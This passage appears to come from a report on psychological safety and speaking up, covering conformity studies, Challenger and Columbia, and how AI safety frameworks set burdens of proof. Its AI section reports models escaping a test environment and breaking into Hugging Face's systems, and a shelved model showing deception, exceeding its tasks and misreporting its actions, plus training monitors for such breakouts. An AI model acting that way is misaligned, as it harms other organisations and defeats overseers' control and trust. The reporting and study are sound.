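Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu et al., 2024) reviewed 217 studies, all of which used self-report and none of which observed behavior. Self-report is a reasonable way to measure psychological safety, because it is a belief and researchers have to ask people what they believe. It is a more serious problem for measuring speaking up, which is a behavior, since about a fifth of the participants in the plank experiment misreported what they had just done.

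Another problem arises when the same person answers all the questions. An employee who likes her job may rate her team as safe, her boss as supportive and her own contributions as frequent, even if none of these affects the others. This shared-method bias may partly explain why Edmondson's correlation between safety and learning fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when outsiders rated the learning. Overlap between the questions may also inflate the higher figure, since one safety statement is about being able to bring up problems and one learning statement is about speaking up to test assumptions. However, Edmondson found that the answers formed two separate groups, as they should if the scales measure different things.

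Only 13 percent of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected were between measures from different sources. Correlations were 27 percent higher when researchers collected both measures from the same source at the same time than when they separated them by source and time. The relationships remained moderate even with the separation, so shared-method bias exaggerates them but doesn't fully account for them. Frazier and colleagues also note that using a different source can understate a real relationship. If an employee feels safe because of how she sees her boss, asking someone else about the boss may miss that.

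In their analysis of individuals, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with subjective ratings of performance but only 0.07 with objective measures. Some of the objective measures were course results, which may have little to do with speaking up, and the gap did not appear in studies of groups. Published studies also found a much stronger link with individual performance than unpublished ones (0.54 compared with 0.19), which may be because journals were more willing to accept impressive results. Claims that psychological safety makes companies perform better therefore deserve more caution than claims that it helps people learn from each other.

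Cause and effect could also run the other way. A team whose members speak up without coming to harm may feel safer as a result, and a successful team may be more relaxed about mistakes. Edmondson surveyed each team only once, so she could not rule this out. She thought safety and learning probably reinforce each other.

Sherf and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly over six months to test whether beliefs about safety and impact shape silence and voice or result from them. Earlier beliefs predicted later silence and voice, but not the reverse. This is much better evidence than a single survey, though something the researchers didn't measure, such as a new manager, could still have changed both. Survey results also go out of date quickly. Frazier and colleagues note that when Liang, Farh and Farh measured safety twice, six weeks apart, the answers correlated at only 0.27. A company that surveys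 its staff once a year could miss a change just before a launch.

### Misuse and the risk of too much safety

Edmondson and Kerrissey argue in a 2025 article that a company can have both psychological safety and high performance, although some critics worry that safety makes people comfortable at the expense of good work. They also reject the idea that a company can create safety by adopting a policy, or that safety depends only on the people at the top. Requiring everyone to speak up does not make anyone believe that it is safe to do so, and colleagues' reactions matter as well as executives'.

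The Field Guide illustrates the difference between safety and niceness with an example from John F. Kennedy's presidency. In its account, Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He then changed how the group worked so that its members had to argue openly, and used the new process during the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. The two crises differed in many other ways, so the example can't show that the new process caused the better outcome.

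Edmondson's *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal "Anything Goes"* treats safety and standards as separate dimensions. A team can have a lot of one and little of the other, and she recommends having both. This answers the claim that safety means low standards by definition, but whether making a team safer sometimes leads its members to work less hard is an empirical question. *Slacking Off in Comfort* (Deng, Leung and colleagues, 2019) and *How safe is too safe?* (Cangiano, 2026) both propose that safety can have harmful effects alongside its benefits.

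Frazier and colleagues describe one study of such an effect. Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found that teams whose members held strongly utilitarian views, judging actions by their consequences, were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. Members who don't fear their colleagues' disapproval may find it easier to propose something dishonest as well as to admit a mistake. The engineer who feels safe questioning a safety test could have a colleague who feels safe suggesting that the team skip it.

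## Unwritten rules about speaking up and the proof asked of uncertain warnings

Some employees stay silent even though their managers are open to criticism and the company gives them ways to raise it. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, traced such cases to untested beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper, which they called implicit voice theories. An employee who holds one may stay silent because speaking up feels wrong, without ever weighing the risks and benefits of a particular warning.

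### Five beliefs about speaking to a boss

Detert and Edmondson began with interviews at a large corporation, where people were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. Larsen, in *In the Presence of Power*, a summary for business owners, puts the number of interviews at 190. Five beliefs kept coming up:

- The boss feels ownership of the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
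- An employee needs solid data or a complete solution before raising a problem.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors is insubordinate.
- Raising it in front of other people embarrasses the boss, who has had no chance to prepare an answer.
- Speaking up harms a person's career.

In a second study, they used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common beyond that corporation. In the third and fourth, they developed a questionnaire of 20 statements, four for each belief, and found that people's answers predicted their silence. Knoll, Neves and colleagues write in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that the beliefs explained some silence that personality, attitudes and working conditions did not.

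People can usually describe these beliefs if asked, but according to Knoll and colleagues, they don't notice how the beliefs affect their own behavior. Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn the beliefs early, from parents, teachers and coaches. They also found that reluctance to speak up often doesn't feel like fear. In a passage that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes, they write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." A promise not to retaliate may therefore do little to encourage someone who doesn't feel threatened.

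Researchers disagree about whether a workplace can change these beliefs. Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 Portuguese organizations. Team membership accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in beliefs, and the beliefs helped explain why employees with more open managers reported less silence. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, studied four organizations and found no such clustering in teams, although the beliefs again explained some withholding that personality and context did not. Knoll and colleagues had a better chance of finding differences between workplaces because they covered many more organizations. But they surveyed people only once, and teams may attract or keep people who already think alike. Even in their data, most of the variation is between members of the same team, so a new, more open manager would probably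 not change everyone's beliefs quickly.

### The demand for solid data

The belief that people need solid data before speaking up matters most for safety work, because it keeps them from raising hunches. In Larsen's summary, people who hold it think that any solution they propose must solve the problem completely and that they must be able to answer every question. The engineer with the suspicious transcripts has three days before the launch but needs a week to get proof, so if she follows this rule, she will not speak up until four days after the launch.

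The rule that people should have solid data before speaking up is partly sensible. It saves managers from chasing every rumor, and engineers are trained to back up what they say, so following it may be more a professional habit than self-protection. Within the teams that Knoll and colleagues studied, fear for one's career, reluctance to go over the boss's head and the expectation that the boss will take offense tended to occur together, while the demand for solid data was only weakly correlated with them. They measured each belief with just two questions, so this is a hint at most. If it is right, a team without fear could still lose most of its early warnings because people wait for solid data before raising them.

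How much proof should a warning need? Suppose that a warning has a 5 percent chance of being right. If it is right and the company ignores it, the company loses 1,000 points. A delay costs 20 points and prevents the loss. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points, so the delay is worth it. In general, the company should delay when

chance that the warning is right > cost of delay ÷ cost of a miss.

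Here the threshold is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 percent. A manager who wants to hear only about problems that are more likely real than not has set it at 50 percent, which silences every warning with a 2 to 50 percent chance of being real. His threshold would be correct if a miss counted for only 40 points, twice as many as the delay. It suits ordinary business problems fairly well, which may be why people apply it to unlikely disasters without noticing.

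The case against acting on weak warnings is also strong. Of 100 warnings that are each 5 percent likely to be right, about 95 will be false alarms. The company is still better off for having acted on all of them, but everyone sees 95 pointless delays, usually caused by the same few people.

Ignoring warnings can even become rational. Suppose that only one warning in ten has a 5 percent chance of being right, the other nine have a 0.5 percent chance, and managers can't tell them apart. The average warning is then 0.95 percent likely to be right, which is below the 2 percent threshold, so managers who ignore every warning are making the correct choice on the information they have. An employee who raises every faint worry therefore makes it harder for her colleagues to be heard.

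People can also abuse the estimates. If someone rates the harm of a miss at a million points, the probability needed to justify a halt falls to 0.002 percent, and almost any story about a disaster would meet it. A manager can raise the threshold by exaggerating the harm of delay.

A quick check avoids much of this argument. Suppose that a colleague could reread the suspicious transcripts tonight at a cost of 2 points and reliably tell whether the problem is real. For 100 warnings at 5 percent each, the expected costs are:

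| Response | Cost of checks | Cost of delays | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Delay for every warning | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Check, then delay if the problem is real | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

When a check takes so few resources, any warning with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being right is worth looking into. Real checks are less reliable, but a company still needs much less evidence to look into a problem than to stop a launch. An employee who believes she needs proof before she speaks up has confused these two standards of evidence.

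### Challenger

NASA, whose employees were devoted to its famous mission, lost two space shuttles after engineers had raised doubts. Official inquiries published the evidence in unusual detail.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal them in time. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and hot gas had leaked past the rings on that flight. The forecast was much colder, and Thiokol recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees.

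NASA managers on the conference call objected that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that the managers had asked him to quantify his concern and he couldn't. He could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

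Boisjoly testified that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, he said, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. The vice president who changed his mind gave much the same account.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission also looked at the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 launches at 66 degrees or above and on all 4 launches at 63 degrees or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure is a little exaggerated, because the commission knew what it was looking for. With one more chart, the engineers might have met even a strict demand for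 data, but they had only a few hours to prepare.

The commission also found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of Thiokol's original recommendation or of the engineers' continued opposition. The engineers had spoken up clearly, but the information only reached managers one level below those officials.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers could not see from the launch films whether it had damaged the wing. They ran a computer model based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller, so they learned little from it.

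A photograph of the wing in orbit could have settled the question, and the Defense Department had equipment that might have taken one. Staff made three separate requests for images in the first week of the flight. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She heard of none and ended the effort. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers had to prove the flight was in danger before managers would get the images, but they needed the images to prove it. The board called this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe.

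Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who had made one of the requests, wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)." He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later told the board that he did not want to jump the chain of command. His explanation closely matches the belief about going over the boss's head, although he had already told his own manager what he thought.

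Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven crew members. The images would have been an easy check, since nobody was asking NASA to cancel anything. Ham had said during the flight that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage, and if that had been true, the images would have been of little use. The board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

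### Did NASA hide the risk or get used to it?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that people at NASA and Thiokol had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives but had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal. When engineers first found damage that the design did not allow for, they analyzed it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. The next flight returned safely with similar damage, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they analyzed it the same way and accepted it too. They did this in formal reviews, and the engineers who opposed the last launch had taken part. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

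If she is right, removing fear would not have helped much during those years, because most people weren't holding anything back. On the last evening, by her account, managers applied their usual standards of evidence, and the engineers' argument did not meet them.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the Challenger accident better than the final months. Boisjoly had warned in a July 1985 memo that a failure of the joint could kill the crew, so at least one engineer no longer saw the damage as normal. His testimony about the burden of proof also conflicts with the idea that the last review was routine. For Columbia, both explanations have good support. Foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board drew heavily on Vaughan's work, and she helped write its report. Yet the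 three requests and Rocha's unsent email show that some people were worried.

The two processes can also reinforce each other. Once a group regards a fault as normal, anyone who objects to it has to supply the proof. At an AI developer, the engineer's manager might sincerely answer that test runs always end early and no released model has caused a disaster yet.

Neither accident can show how much NASA's mission contributed, because both inquiries also found heavy pressure to keep to a schedule. Inquiries follow disasters, so they also can't show how many equally worried engineers turned out to be wrong.

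### Safety frameworks as rules of proof

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. Depending on its wording, it can put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a danger threshold, and also for one that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it did not yet know whether the model needed these protections, and acknowledged that its filters might sometimes block harmless requests.

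Anthropic could take this precaution and still release the model. If safeguards work as well as a delay but have a downside of 5 points instead of 20 in the earlier calculation, they are worth adding for any danger with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being real.

Under a rule like this, the engineer would only have to show that the test can't establish that the model is safe, which is much easier than proving that the model is dangerous. The transcripts she already has may be enough.

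But the companies write these rules themselves and can change them. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had altered an earlier commitment before the Opus 4 release. In the discussion that followed, one reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the commitment, since it was treating the safeguards as provisional.

OpenAI faced a harder decision in 2026, because its framework can require a halt. The framework's highest danger level is called Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it in cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

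On August 7, after a few days of tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of an earlier security incident. The company was still holding back its largest planned training run, though some smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI did not have proof that the tighter controls were necessary until September 1, more than three weeks after it had introduced them, when it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws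 in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI also adopted a rule of proof for daily work. Software monitors its models during training and testing and alerts staff if a model seems to be breaking out of its permitted limits. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof at Thiokol, where engineers had to prove that there was a danger. Because software raises the alarm, no employee has to risk her reputation by doing so. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and it warned users of Astra that similar safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

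### Who decides that a threshold has been passed?

Some critics thought OpenAI should have acted earlier. In July, its newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes several specialists who believed this met the definition of Critical, which under OpenAI's own policy would have required it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether the company disputed the designation.

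OpenAI did not answer that question at the time. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed Sol as High, the level below Critical, and in September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical.

The wording allows both views. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold. But he conceded that the flaws they exploited might not cover "all severity levels," which could require more serious ones. A break-in at one company also doesn't show that a model can attack many well-protected systems, though it could satisfy the other definition.

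The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. OpenAI has a reasonable case that no one has shown the July models were Critical. But with Astra, the company asked whether it could rule out the Critical level, and a real attack on another company makes that hard to do for the July models. A framework can require caution under uncertainty and still let the developer choose which of these standards to apply.

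A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. According to Nolan, critics said that OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard. The company replied that the safeguard applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. By then it had added what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended before staff can use it internally. Later that month, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said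 the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and one of how it reported its own actions.

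This is good evidence that a safety concern can stop a launch at a leading developer, even a few weeks before the planned date. However, the researchers had two poor test results and an earlier model to compare them with, which gave them the solid data that the unwritten rule requires. The engineer's position is harder, because her test produced a good result and she only suspects it is wrong.

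## Experiments on dissent and trials to make speaking up safer

The engineer at the launch review has to decide whether to contradict a room full of colleagues. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch observed how people handled a much simpler version of this choice, in which the group was plainly wrong.

### One person against the room

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes groups of seven to nine male college students who took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were secretly working with Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard nearly all of the others' answers before giving his own.

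People normally make mistakes on Asch's line-matching task less than 1 percent of the time. When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer, his 123 subjects also answered wrongly 36.8 percent of the time, or in four or five of the 12 rounds on average. About a quarter never went along with the group, and some did nearly every time.

Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some of those who gave in had quickly decided that the group must be right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. The 36.8 percent therefore includes both answers from people who kept their disagreement to themselves and answers from people who had changed their minds. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often he had done so, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they speak up.

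Subjects made errors 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and further opponents added little. They made only a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when the other dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice. A colleague who raises a mistaken objection at the launch review might therefore make it easier for the engineer to raise a sound one. Counting only the delays caused by false alarms leaves out this benefit.

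Subjects who lost their ally soon gave in again. In one version, 27 subjects had a truthful partner for six rounds, and 18 of them resisted the majority completely. The partner then began to agree with the majority, and the subjects' errors rose to about the level of subjects who never had an ally. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. Something similar may have happened on the Challenger conference call, where nobody objected after Thiokol's managers withdrew their recommendation to delay the launch.

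Later researchers have mostly found the same effect, though often a smaller one. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 percent. In their own experiment, with 202 people recruited on a Swiss university campus, the error rate was 33 percent. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes a 1980 British replication that found almost no conformity. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such studies, notes that about two-thirds of the answers Asch's subjects gave under pressure were independent.

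Misjudging a line has no consequences, so Franzen and Mader paid half of their subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Errors in that group fell to 25 percent. But Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, with 90 participants, in which a prize for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task and raised it on a hard one. The engineer's problem is more like the hard task because the transcripts are ambiguous, and someone who badly wants the right answer has good reason to consider what other people think. She can also stay silent at the review, whereas Asch's subjects had to answer.

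Franzen and Mader's subjects were strangers to each other, and it is still unknown whether friends would pressure a dissenter more or tolerate her better. The answer matters for companies whose employees are close because they share a mission.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If one dissenter helps so much, a company could appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view whatever she believes. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent.

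Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high amount. When he disagreed, he was either giving his real opinion or playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. His arguments were identical in both cases.

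Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Sincere dissent led them to think about it in more varied ways, while the devil's advocate mainly led them to find more support for what they already believed. Nemeth explains this result in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* by saying that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, but "you can't argue with the person who's pretending."

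Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and putting people who really disagreed in the same group did more to prevent this than using a devil's advocate. A company could apply this by inviting doubters to its launch reviews, but only if they have already told someone about their doubts.

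AI developers often use red teams, groups assigned to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. A red team resembles a devil's advocate because its members criticize on instruction. But in Nemeth's experiments assigned and sincere dissenters made the same arguments, whereas a red team can produce new evidence, such as a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack. Colleagues can check that evidence whatever they think of the team's motives. Nemeth's results are more relevant to someone assigned only to argue against a launch at a review meeting. Colleagues may treat that person's objections as a formality, and executives may believe they have heard the opposition when an engineer with real doubts has said nothing. The engineer may even feel less need to speak because objecting is now someone else's job.

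Neither experiment shows that appointed critics are useless, and neither measured whether a company made a better decision.

### Trials with managers

Researchers have also run randomized trials in real companies to see whether managers can make employees feel safer. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, worked with Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of the Swiss company Novartis. In the fall of 2021, they randomly divided its teams into three groups:

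- In the "needs" group, managers received emails and a one-page guide that encouraged regular one-to-one meetings about what mattered most to each employee, such as career plans or work-life balance.
- In the "tasks" group, managers received the same emails, but their guide was about removing obstacles to people's work.
- In the control group, managers heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

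*Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025), by one of the three researchers, reports results for 544 teams with 4,349 employees. The 2022 paper mentions more than 1,000 teams, but only about half had the survey data needed to measure the effect. After six weeks, psychological safety was 1.7 points higher on a 100-point scale in the needs group than in the control group, or 14 percent of a standard deviation. This is equivalent to one member of a nine-person team raising her rating by 15 points while the other ratings stay the same. The effect in the tasks group was half as large and could have been due to chance.

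The average team had already rated its psychological safety at about 83 points, so many teams had little room to improve. Among the third of teams that started lowest, the needs meetings raised safety by 4.9 points. Fernández Castro treats this breakdown as exploratory, but it suggests that a company should start with its least safe teams. The treatment was also very cheap, and managers were free to ignore it.

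Employees also rated a statement about the whole company, "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences." Neither kind of meeting had a clear effect on these ratings. So an employee can come to trust her own team more while remaining just as worried about executives. The researchers could not follow the groups for long, because Sandoz began sharing the findings with all its employees in January 2022.

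Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, followed teams for longer. They randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had already received. In the first group, the engineer's manager might ask, "What could I do better?" In the second, he might tell the team that his own boss had criticized him for dismissing a doubt before an earlier launch. A year later, sharing criticism had improved psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not.

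Two years after the trial, Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees to find out why. Beasley recounts in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* that asking for feedback worked at first, but most leaders then became defensive or ignored what they heard. Leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed to keep doing so, and their employees began to share more in return. Sharing criticism did not make the leaders seem less competent. This explanation relies on what people remembered, so it is less certain than the trial's result, but it fits the earlier evidence that employees need to see managers act on what they hear.

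A more recent trial tested a group program for employees. *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying* (2025) reports that employees in the program felt slightly safer with their supervisors and teams than the control group did, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Part of this difference arose because employees in the control group felt less safe as the trial went on, so the program may have prevented a decline as well as causing an improvement. Managers showed no significant change.

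These trials all measured what people said about their teams. Fernández Castro also ran one that recorded behavior, in 78 branches of a large Ugandan bank. In half of them, the bank gave public awards to the employees whom colleagues and supervisors had rated most helpful. Six months later, employees in those branches were 25 percent more likely to accept an invitation to share their expertise. In a test two months after the awards began, the awards made employees 30 percent more likely to take part if top managers would know, but had no effect when employees knew their participation would stay private. A company could give similar awards to employees who raise doubts, though these might work less well because colleagues, who usually welcome help, may resent a warning that delays their work.

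### Training doctors to object

Medical researchers can stage an emergency without endangering a patient and watch people decide whether to object. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports an experiment of this kind with 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Each took part in a simulated operation with three occasions to speak up, involving a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist respectively. A randomly chosen half attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and the others attended it afterwards.

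The researchers analyzed the videos and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any of the three occasions. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was uncertainty about the issue, which is also the engineer's main difficulty.

With about 35 people in each group, a trial can easily miss a moderate effect. If half of the untrained doctors objected, for example, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the workshop raised that share to about 80 percent. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes another simulation workshop, by Pian-Smith and colleagues, after which anesthesiologists did speak up more. However, the researchers had told the anesthesiologists to expect chances to practice speaking up, so the participants may have been looking for something to object to.

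Training seems to work better when researchers ask people how they expect to behave. *Speak Up! Simulation Workshop* reports on 151 medical trainees who practiced responding to insulting or prejudiced remarks. Of the 80 who answered a survey afterwards, about half said they had become more likely to speak up, and none said they had become less likely. The study had no control group, and people who have just finished a workshop may want to say it helped.

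Changing a team's routine may be more useful than training individuals. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* reports on surgical teams that introduced a structured briefing during operations. Anesthesia staff and two groups of operating-room staff then rated speaking up as easier, while resident doctors gave it high ratings throughout. The study compared ratings before and after the change without randomization, so something else could have caused the improvement. Anesthesia staff also found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when a warning may matter most.

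### How far the trials are from a launch decision

Of the randomized trials, only the one with anesthesiologists measured whether people objected, and it found no clear effect.

| What researchers randomly assigned | What they measured | Last measurement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one meetings about personal needs | Reported safety | After six weeks | Small rise in teams, none company-wide |
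| Leaders sharing criticism of themselves | Reported safety | One year | Rise |
| Leaders asking for feedback | Reported safety | One year | No lasting rise |
| Awards for helpful colleagues | Offers of help | Six months | Rise |
| A 50-minute workshop | Objections in a simulation | Same course | No clear change |

An AI developer therefore has good reason to ask its leaders to share criticism of themselves, but it can't assume that more employees will then object to a launch. The stakes are also very different. An anesthesiologist who objects may delay one operation, for a patient everyone in the room can see, while an engineer who objects to a launch would be asking executives to delay the company's main product because of a possible fault in a test. None of the trials put an employee in the engineer's position or measured whether a warning changed a decision.

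An AI developer could run a more realistic trial by planting faults in test results and counting how many employees report them. In a similar medical study, described in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting of the Society in Europe* (2022), Jan Schmutz and colleagues had a doctor deliberately break minor hygiene rules in front of anesthesia teams to see whether anyone would speak up. The developer could randomly choose which teams' leaders share criticism of themselves, then compare how many planted faults each team reports. It would have to tell staff in advance that some results will contain planted faults, and correct the faults before anyone uses those results to make a real decision.

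Even this trial would make speaking up look easier than it is. Employees who know that a fault may have been planted have less reason to fear looking foolish, and executives lose nothing when someone finds it. The company would learn whether its teams notice and report problems, but not how its executives respond when a real warning threatens a launch.

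## Studies of how mission and loyalty affect dissent

Believing in a company's mission can make an employee care more about giving a warning, but it can also make being punished for it hurt more. In the engineer's calculation, she speaks only if her belief in the mission multiplies the benefit of speaking more than 1.6 times as much as it multiplies the cost. Studies of zookeepers, students, online workers and US federal employees have examined parts of this question, but none of them sampled employees of AI developers.

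### Zookeepers with a calling

Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, studied zookeepers, who accept low pay and few chances of promotion because they love the work. They interviewed keepers in the United States, formed hypotheses from the interviews, and tested them in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos. Many keepers saw their work as a calling, something they were meant to do and had a moral duty to do well. These keepers found more meaning in their jobs, were more willing to give up money, free time and comfort for the work, and held their zoo to a higher standard.

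Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling tended to earn less. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggests that managers may pay such people less "because they know you won't quit." If he is right, managers could ignore their complaints for the same reason. Low pay could also be the cause, since people who have accepted it may come to describe their work as a calling to make sense of their choice.

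But Thompson also warned that employees with a calling "may become a thorn in management's side." When they disagree with a decision, they feel moral outrage as well as disappointment, and they can be more critical of their coworkers. The study therefore gives some support to both sides, but it doesn't establish whether outraged employees speak up. A keeper who thinks the zoo is neglecting an animal might confront her manager or accept the situation as one more sacrifice.

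### Choosing between fairness and loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argued that anyone who considers reporting a colleague has to choose between fairness (holding everyone to the same rules) and loyalty (favoring one's own group), both of which most people value. They tested this in five studies of online workers.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 142 people to write a short essay arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. The participants then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a 7-point scale, the average likelihood was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. The difference was large when the offender was a family member (4.44 compared with 3.56) and very small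 when the offender was a stranger (5.48 compared with 5.37). When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people, the overall difference was smaller (4.67 compared with 4.30).

These were imagined offenses, so the researchers also gave 157 workers a chance to report someone they believed was real. The workers first wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among people who used the same online marketplace. They then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and rated whether he had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block him from future studies. The average rating was 4.36 after the fairness essays and 3.72 after the loyalty essays. However, the workers would never meet this person and risked nothing by reporting him.

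In another of the studies, 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Independent readers found that fairness played a part in 44 of the 61 decisions to report, and loyalty in 36 of the 74 decisions to keep quiet. People may settle on a flattering reason afterwards.

The experiments had no group that wrote a neutral essay, so they can't show whether thinking about loyalty made people less willing to report or thinking about fairness made them more willing. The loyalty was also mostly to people such as friends, relatives and coworkers, not to a purpose. This may matter a great deal, since Hildreth et al. (2016) found that reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behavior. One possible explanation is that a person can be loyal to the wrongdoer or to the group the wrongdoer harms.

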